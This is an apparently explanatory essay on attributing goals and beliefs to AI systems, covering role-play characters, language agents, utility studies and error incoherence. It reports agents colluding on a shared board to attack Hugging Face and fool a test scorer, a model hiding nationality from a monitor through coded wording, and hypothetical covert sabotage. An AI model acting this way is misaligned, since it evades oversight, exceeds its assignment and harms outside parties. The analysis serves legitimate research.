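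Even calling his oversight a mistake requires a further choice. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the matching algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it treats as the same although they differ. A slightly different algorithm that includes this exception fits the network perfectly. To say that the network made a mistake, we have to prefer the algorithm that fits less well, perhaps because it is simpler or because the larger system corrects such errors.

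Experiments don't settle the choice between the two descriptions of the warehouse robot either. If the owner moves a shelf and the robot finds a new route to it, she has evidence that the shelf's position guides the robot's choices. If an engineer deletes the instruction to turn left at a certain junction and the robot starts going straight on, he has evidence that the instruction guided them too. Each has found a real cause and can use it to change what the robot does.

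## Which part of an AI system built on a language model could have goals?

The warehouse robot's owner and its engineer agreed about which machine they were describing, but people may not agree on that when they describe a system built on a language model. Suppose a shoe shop runs a chatbot called Max on a language model it rents from an AI company, and Max keeps recommending expensive shoes. What, if anything, has the goal of making customers spend more?

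| What might have the goal | Where the goal should show up | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network, meaning the numbers fixed by training | In every product that uses the same network, even a homework tutor | Further training |
| The character Max | Wherever the instructions call for Max | Instructions for another character |
| One conversation | In that chat only | Starting a new chat |
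| An agent with tools and memory | Across many chats and days | Editing its notes |
| A group of agents | In what they do together | Cutting their communication, though not replacing one member |

These predictions differ, so we can compare them. Suppose the network recommends one of two products 1,000 times for various shops, and plays Max in 100 of those cases. As Max, it picks the expensive product 90% of the time, and in the other 900 cases it picks at random. Someone who attributes the goal to the network will expect the expensive product about 54% of the time and needs about 995 bits to record the choices, compared with 1,000 for a plain list. Someone who attributes the goal to Max needs about 947. Stating any goal would take more than the five bits saved by attributing it to the network, so in this case the goal belongs to the character.

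### One network, two ways of being right

Some philosophers take seriously the idea that the network itself could have goals. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether large language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and look at both their inner representations and their dispositions to act. They think the models' inner representations do well by the standards of several philosophical theories of representation.

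But a network may not store a belief in one place and consult it whenever the subject comes up. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, to judge whether a banana is yellow by recalling the banana's color and comparing it with the color in the question. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they asked the model whether a banana's color is yellow, and then whether it is red, and traced what produced each yes-or-no answer.

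The researchers found that certain attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, responded directly to how well the color and the fruit go together. They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the fruit's color. One set of heads responded to a match and led to "yes", while another responded to a mismatch and led to "no". When the researchers weakened the signal for yellow in these heads' input and added one for red, the answer changed from yes to no, even though the question still asked about yellow.

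The same heads helped the model judge sums. It accepted 18 + 5 = 23 and rejected 18 + 6 = 23, apparently without adding the numbers. It seems to have detected that 18 and 23 are five apart and compared that difference with the second number in the sum. Kamath and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model uses separate mechanisms to compute answers and to judge them.

The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* goes further and describes the two mechanisms as unconnected. It quotes Joshua Batson, a co-author of the paper, who compared the model to a book that recommends pizza on page five and pasta on page 17. Nobody asks what such a book really thinks, because books don't have opinions.

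The experiment doesn't quite support that, because it traced how the model judges a claim about bananas but not how it answers "What color is a banana?" The two mechanisms may well share parts. People also judge some answers without computing them. Kamath and colleagues point out that anyone can see, without multiplying, that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331, and we don't conclude from this that a person contains two believers.

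How often the two mechanisms disagree matters more. Suppose a model names the color of a fruit correctly 95% of the time, judges sentences about the color correctly 95% of the time, and makes the two kinds of mistake independently. For about 9.5% of fruits, one answer will be right and the other wrong. If both answers came from a single stored belief, a false belief would make both wrong, and they would never disagree. So we should be less confident in predicting one answer from the other, but attributing the belief that bananas are yellow would still predict most of what the model says about them.

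Batson's comparison is more persuasive for tastes than for claims about bananas. A novel has no favorite food, but its characters may, and a reader who knows them can predict what they will order.

### Max and the actor

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, and two colleagues argued in 2023 that we should describe chatbots as playing roles. In one of their examples, a chatbot plays Twenty Questions and is supposed to think of an object. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot need not have chosen one. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits.

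It would therefore be a mistake to say that the chatbot believes the object is a teapot. It is more useful to say that it aims to play properly, since we can then predict that whatever it names will fit its answers. On Shanahan's view, beliefs and goals belong to a character, and the network is not committed to any single character.

The character's goals still matter, because even if the chatbot is only playing Max, a pushy salesman, customers still buy expensive shoes. But we may also want to know whether anything behind the role has goals that could override it. An actor playing Macbeth would stop if someone in the front row collapsed. Similarly, suppose a customer tells Max that she has chest pains, and the chatbot drops the sales talk and tells her to call an ambulance. We could have predicted this by attributing a goal to the usual assistant, the default character of most language models,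 but not from Max's goal of selling shoes.

Researchers who study deception run into the same difficulty. The default assistant has generally been reluctant to deceive, so they often put the model in a fictional situation that encourages it to. Smith and colleagues argue that this makes it unclear whether the model intends to deceive or is following an instruction to play a deceptive character. Asking the model outside the story doesn't settle the question, because a good deceiver would also say it had only been acting.

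They add that a prompt can change what a model seems to believe. Suppose a user pastes in a notice that the city museum has moved to Hill Street, then asks for directions. The chatbot sends her to Hill Street, but in another chat, without the notice, it sends someone to the old address on River Road. If we treat the network as one believer, it contradicts itself, and we might even accuse it of lying to one of the users. If we treat each conversation as having its own beliefs, both answers are honest. A person who read the notice would also change her mind, but she would then give everybody the new address.

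David Chalmers has argued that what a user talks to is better understood as a thread of conversation than as the trained network or a particular computer. The computer is a poor candidate because successive replies in one chat can come from different machines, and each machine serves many users at once.

If we attribute goals to each conversation separately, though, we often have too few choices to justify them. If Max makes ten recommendations in a chat and picks the expensive shoes 90% of the time, knowing his goal saves about five bits, which is less than it takes to state the goal. Over a thousand such chats it saves about 5,300 bits, and we have to state it only once. A goal specific to one short conversation is therefore seldom worth attributing unless the user has stated it, for example by asking for help finding a cheap pair. A conversation in which an AI system works on a program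 for hours may contain thousands of choices, so a goal specific to that conversation could be worth attributing.

### An agent that keeps notes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute beliefs and desires to language agents, in which a language model is only one component. They compare the model to the cerebral cortex and say that, on its own, it can't form memories or carry out long-term plans. A chatbot can persist beyond a single conversation if it has somewhere to store information.

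In Smallville, the simulated town where one resident planned a Valentine's Day party, the language model scored the memories in each resident's file for importance, picked out the relevant ones and drew general conclusions from them, for instance about the resident's relationships. It then turned the file into a plan, which the resident could revise as things happened.

Every resident relied on the same language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet their goals differed. Someone who knew only the language model could not have predicted who would organize the party, but someone who had read the sentence in that resident's file could have done so easily. The invitations would presumably stop if we deleted that sentence, and would presumably continue if we kept the file and replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with another capable model.

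The residents' goals also affected what they paid attention to, because the software checked those goals when deciding whether a resident should react to something new. Some philosophers think directing attention is part of what a desire does. Others would still not attribute full-fledged beliefs to the residents. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something is partly a matter of being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so on his view a system with the right behavior and thought processes but no experiences would be a borderline believer.

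Goals can also seem to belong to two copies of a network working together. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to judge loan applications. One copy summarized each application, and another read the summary and made the decision. The researchers had deliberately biased the data so that favoring certain nationalities earned more reward, but a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The first copy began to describe applicants from the disfavored countries in more critical language, which got the information past the monitor.

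The pair behaves as if it were trying to discriminate without getting caught. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the first copy just acquired a habit of harsher wording, because its training was so narrow, though they say this needs testing. One test would be to tell the first copy that the monitor was gone. If it kept using coded language, that would point to a habit. If it started stating the nationality openly, we would have some reason to attribute to it the aim of getting the information through.

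### Seven hundred agents and a scorer

A much larger case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to exchange messages. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

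METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. In a summary, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports that learning about the scorer was the most common reason the agents gave for joining the group in their written reasoning. Some also hoped to find solutions to particular tasks, or to get infrastructure or credentials that the group could share.

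Their interest in the scorer makes sense only given a false belief about what it checked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and thought the scorer would also check how they got the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. An observer who knew how the test worked but not what the agents believed would have expected them to hand in their answers and stop, rather than go on looking for a way to fool the scorer.

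The attack involved mostly one unreleased OpenAI model, which the company described as highly persistent. Greenblatt estimates that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. We can attribute to the network a tendency to join the attack after finding the board, but not a desire to attack Hugging Face, because the great majority of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, and so did agents that arrived during the attack. Knowing this tendency would have helped OpenAI most in predicting whether one more copy would join after finding the board.

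Each agent's own task explains why it looked for ways to cheat, but not why some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail. METR describes recruiters that sought out agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to take such risks for the sake of the rest. One recruiter argued that its target had already seen an answer it shouldn't have, and so had no score left to lose. An agent that cared only about its own score would then have had no reason to refuse, but no reason to agree either. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". They joined the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their assignment.

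We could instead attribute one goal to the whole board, to find a general way of fooling the scorer. This description is short and predicts a good deal. Agents worked on several approaches at once, and hundreds of them stopped what they were doing when Hugging Face looked like a promising source of information. The goal also lasted longer than any one agent's part in pursuing it. The agent that founded the board passed its research to a later one with the same task and a larger budget, which then handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

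But "each of these agents wants to fool the scorer" is just as short, and it predicts the cheating and the interest in Hugging Face equally well. Attributing a goal to the group is justified only where agents did things that made sense for the group and not for themselves, such as dividing up the work or sacrificing their own runs. Even there, two individual goals, fooling the scorer and helping one's peers, together explain most of the same behavior. The board was also less orderly than an ant colony in how it made choices. Its members duplicated one another's work and came into conflict, and a few used the board to look for legitimate solutions.

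Someone watching the board on July 10 could best have predicted where the group's effort would go next from the group's goal, but to decide which agents to shut down, they would have needed to know which ones were coordinating the others.

However, METR inferred the purpose from records after the attack, and nobody had used it to make a forecast. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, but METR had not seen them beforehand. The sharp drop in activity against Hugging Face on July 12 does fit the inferred goal, and METR attributes it partly to the lack of anything useful about the scorer. But METR also notes that many runs, including those of the main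 coordinators, had just ended, so we can't tell how much the first reason contributed.

### Whose purpose was it?

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025), the philosopher Christian List objects that Dennett's definition, which rests on usefulness, makes agency seem largely in the eye of the beholder. He asks instead whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an agent, and he treats the fact that we can't do without such explanations as evidence that they are true. If we gave them up for people, he points out, economics and history would have to describe us the way we describe drifting air molecules.

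List counts a system as having free will if it is an intentional agent, it has alternatives to choose from, and its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. He doesn't claim that any current AI system meets these conditions, but the July agents are an interesting test case. Most of those on the board joined the attack, but at least one judged it malicious and stayed out, which suggests that the others had an alternative. Their belief about the scorer also seems to have made a difference, since without it they would have had little reason to attack.

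It is harder to say what would count as a belief of the whole board. The best candidate is the warning about the scorer that agents passed on to newcomers. Nobody tried replacing it with a message that the scorer checked only the answers. If hundreds of agents had then changed course, that would have been some evidence that the shared message guided the group.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea asks for more than a useful pattern. He thinks accounts of agency that require real inner representations, as Fodor's did, should also require some unity of purpose (*Representation and Agency*). A network that plays a salesman in one chat and a tutor in the next would be unlikely to meet that requirement, but an agent that works from one set of notes for a month might.

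Shea also argues, in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea 2026), that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, but that these come from outside, whereas living things have purposes of their own. He doesn't think that having one's own purposes requires being made of living tissue. He thinks AI systems could come to have them, and sees tiny hints of this already, but he would prefer to develop AI systems as powerful tools and leave having purposes of their own to living things.

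Shea holds that current systems lack purposes of their own even when they pursue goals that don't match those of the people who made them. That view is compatible with the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI wanted, because the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. Knowing whether the agents had purposes of their own would not have helped anyone predict what they would do during the attack, because an agent that wants to fool a scorer behaves the same way wherever the goal came from.

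Where the agents' purposes came from might matter once the test was over. A fox that has eaten today will hunt again tomorrow, whatever anyone wants from it. Suppose OpenAI had cancelled the test, told the agents so, and left them running. Stopping or waiting for another task would fit Shea's account. If they had gone on gathering computers and credentials for the board, it would be much harder to argue that their purposes came only from outside.

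## Do language models grow more coherent as they grow more capable?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could hardly have worked together if each one's goals had changed from hour to hour. Two studies seem to disagree about whether more capable models are also more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that the preferences of larger models fit a utility function better. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Hot Mess of AI* that the longer models reason, the less consistent their mistakes become, and that making models larger doesn't reliably fix this.

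### Five hundred outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. In most experiments, they asked each question ten times, then swapped the two options and asked again, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

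A model that picks the kayak over a horse seven times in ten doesn't have a simple ranking of the two. The researchers therefore assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. If the averages are equal, it should choose each outcome half the time.

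The fitted utilities were better at predicting the choices of more capable models, with capability measured by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers also estimated how often a model's preferences among three outcomes would form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, but for the largest models the estimate was below 1%.

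A utility function like this easily passes Dennett's test for a real pattern. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so listing which option a model usually picks from each pair would take 124,750 bits. The utility function has 1,000 numbers. If each takes ten bits and the function predicts 90% of the choices, the function and the corrections for its wrong predictions take about 68,500 bits in total.

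Mazeika and colleagues then looked for signs that the utilities do more than summarize answers. Larger models' utilities for gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, were closer to the average utility of the possible results, as decision theory requires. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the models would save from a fire at a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Picking at random from ten paintings would match it 10% of the time, so the utilities help to predict these answers, though they leave a lot unexplained. The questions also tested only what the models said they would do.

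### How firm are these preferences?

The same researchers checked whether changes that shouldn't matter affected the preferences of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed them after long passages about software. In each case the new utilities correlated strongly with the old ones.

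This is good evidence that the preferences don't depend on one exact wording, but weaker evidence about close choices. Almost any sensible ranking puts an asteroid strike below a kayak, and with outcomes that far apart, the correlation would stay high even if many choices between similar outcomes flipped. The checks also covered only two models from one company.

When a model had no strong preference, the order of the options often decided its answer. GPT-4o tended to say "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to say "B", whichever outcome the letter stood for. Taken at face value, such answers mean that the model prefers the kayak to the horse and also the horse to the kayak. Mazeika and colleagues averaged the two orders, which turns the contradiction into indifference. They argue that models have learned to express indifference this way, since the averaged data fit a utility function much better.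 But if the models simply had a habit of picking one letter, averaging would cancel it and also improve the fit, so the better fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

The averages can also conflict with what a model says when asked directly. The researchers fitted a curve to GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of lives in each country, then calculated how many lives in one country were worth as much to the model as one life in another. They found that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, but it may deny favoring any country if asked. The utilities better predict how it will answer more questions like those used to estimate them, and the denial better predicts how it will answer the direct question, but we can't tell from either how it would distribute medicine.

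The preferences also depend on the character the model is playing. When the researchers told a model to answer as particular politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. Here the coherent preferences belong to the character, and one network can play many characters.

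Training can change the preferences too. Mazeika and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly on comparisons it hadn't seen rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the share of open-ended answers in which it chose the option with its highest utility fell from 36.6% to 30.0%. The researchers consider this share mostly preserved, and the drop is fairly small, but it suggests that changes in the model's answers to A-or-B questions don't fully carry over to other settings.

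### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

Hägele and colleagues studied mistakes. They wanted to know whether models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and its average answer. Incoherence here means variance divided by error, which is the share of the error that comes from inconsistency.

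The simplest version scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| How the model answers one question | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same wrong answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is right half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Is right 90% of the time | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single question scored this way, incoherence is the share of right answers. The model that does best has the highest incoherence, because its few mistakes are departures from what it usually does. Incoherence is more informative over many questions, where it is the sum of the variances divided by the total error. A model that is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest scores 0. A model that is right half the time on every question has the same accuracy but scores 0.5.

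The researchers mainly used a version based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions, but other versions gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all current in summer 2025. The tasks included MMLU, the harder science exam GPQA, repairing real software, and questions about how an AI would respond to events such as being disconnected.

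### Length, difficulty and size

On all of these tasks, models' mistakes were less consistent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one example, which the researchers picked for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected almost every time they asked it.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To check, the researchers divided the answers to each question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the answers with more reasoning were much less consistent. By contrast, instructing models to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

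As Qwen3 models got larger, their mistakes on easy MMLU questions became more consistent, while those on the hardest questions became somewhat less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest ones. Google's open Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on hard MMLU questions, but Llama 3 models didn't.

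Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks ended up closer to that point. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seem to have learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Their other evidence about size is a small survey. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, famous people and institutions by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent. But the people ranking coherence were asked to judge both how well a single fixed goal explains something's behavior and how far it avoids undermining itself. A person with ten hobbies need not be undermining herself, even though her behavior is hard to explain by one goal.

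### What critics said about the hot mess

Critics objected to the word "incoherence". By this measure, a machine that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent, while one that is right 99.9% of the time on every question scores 0.999 for incoherence. They also pointed out that acting randomly can be the best way to pursue a goal, as it is in rock, paper, scissors.

Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error incoherence". In a revised blog post, they explain that it describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many, and they describe its relationship with model size as inconsistent. They can also fairly reply that a failure that differs each time is less dangerous than every copy of a model pursuing the same bad plan.

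That reply works for accidental failures but not for deliberate, hidden ones. Suppose a model sabotaged one task in a thousand, chosen at random to avoid a visible pattern. It would also score 0.999, and this measure wouldn't distinguish it from a model that was occasionally careless.

Critics also doubted that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. For some questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make any answer look plausible. The pattern would then come from the questions, and comparing long and short responses to the same question doesn't rule this out. A model may also reason for longer because it is evenly split between two answers, in which case the uncertainty causes the length.

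Another objection was that the result is obvious, because harder tasks lead to more blunders. But on any single question in the table above, being wrong more often lowers the score. Suppose a model is always right on nine easy questions and always wrong on a tenth, and is right 60% of the time on each of ten hard ones. It scores 0 on the easy set and 0.6 on the hard set. If it gave the same wrong answer every time to each hard question, it would score 0 on that set too. So the result does provide some information about how models fail on hard questions.

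The most useful criticism is that the measure combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of an instruction it received at the start of a long task, fail to look for information it needed, or have all the information and still choose badly because its training left it with conflicting values. One critic suggested repeating the instruction just before the decision, and separately prompting the agent to look for more information. Failures that persisted through both changes would be due to its values. If a reminder fixes the mistake, the goal we attributed to the agent was probably right, and the agent had only lost track of it.

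Bias has a similar problem. A model that always gets a chemistry question wrong because it doesn't know the answer has the same bias as one that knows the answer and withholds it. Telling them apart requires a separate measurement of what each model can do.

### Able to measure, but not bothering

In the spring of 2025, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and scored them on how fully they used their abilities.

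In the tower-building task, models had to measure blocks with an unreliable ruler and pick the two tallest. A single measurement of an 8 cm block was typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements would be off by about 0.2 cm. The researchers told the models that they could measure more than once. Every model took more measurements when estimating a block's height was the whole task than when it was the first step in building a tower.

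In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some of these, one action in five went wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia appeared as distractions. Most models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so, and the evidence that they fell short was inconclusive. Encouraging prompts helped only a little.

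Taking fewer measurements might be a sensible way to save effort, but the researchers scored only the towers, so the models gained nothing by it. These results also complicate the distinction between bias and variance, because variance in a model's results doesn't rule out a stable tendency behind them. A model that always measures too little will still pick different blocks each time it faces the same set, because each measurement is noisy, so its mistakes will look random. We could predict them much better if we knew about the habit.

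### Averaging answers and counting them

The conflict between Mazeika's and Hägele's results is smaller than it seems, partly because the two papers treat randomness in opposite ways. Suppose a model picks one answer 70% of the time. If the answer is a preference, Mazeika and colleagues can fit that rate perfectly with two utilities about half a unit apart, so the model counts as coherent. If the question has a right answer and the model picks it 70% of the time, Hägele and colleagues' simple score puts its incoherence at 0.7.

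Averaging removes most of this incoherence. If we average ten answers at a time, the bias² stays at 0.09 but the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.021, and incoherence drops to about 0.19. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers on GPQA, the variance likewise fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, and the bias stayed the same. Mazeika and colleagues averaged repeated answers before they looked for a utility function, so they had already removed much of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured.

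The tasks in the studies also required very different amounts of work. Mazeika's models answered with one letter, whereas Hägele's could write pages of reasoning or take dozens of actions first. Where the tasks were most alike, the results agree fairly well. Larger models were more decisive about outcomes, and their mistakes on easy questions were more consistent. The disorder appeared mostly in long reasoning and long sequences of actions. Researchers could test whether length is responsible by giving Mazeika's 500 outcomes to a reasoning model and checking whether its choices form more cycles when it reasons for longer. Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected suggest that they might, but one extreme example isn't enough to establish this.

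Both descriptions can be useful. A company whose chatbot makes a million small recommendations should care about the chatbot's average preferences, because a slight but steady bias will affect thousands of customers. An engineer who puts one agent in charge of a power plant needs to know how much the agent's behavior varies, because she gets only one run and can't average out an accident.

Mistakes on long tasks can still be systematic. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested on grids made most of its mistaken moves toward a useless key when one was present. In a more serious example, about 700 of the July agents joined the same attack, mostly to learn about the scorer. These agents ran on much newer models than those in Hägele's experiments. Hägele and colleagues allow for such cases. They expect badly chosen training goals to produce consistent failures, and they recommend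 paying more attention to models that learn to cheat for rewards. But the July agents were reading one another's messages on a shared board, which may largely explain why they agreed. Their agreement therefore doesn't show how consistent each agent would have been alone. To find that out, researchers would have to run many copies of one agent on the same long task without letting them communicate, and see whether they went wrong in the same way.
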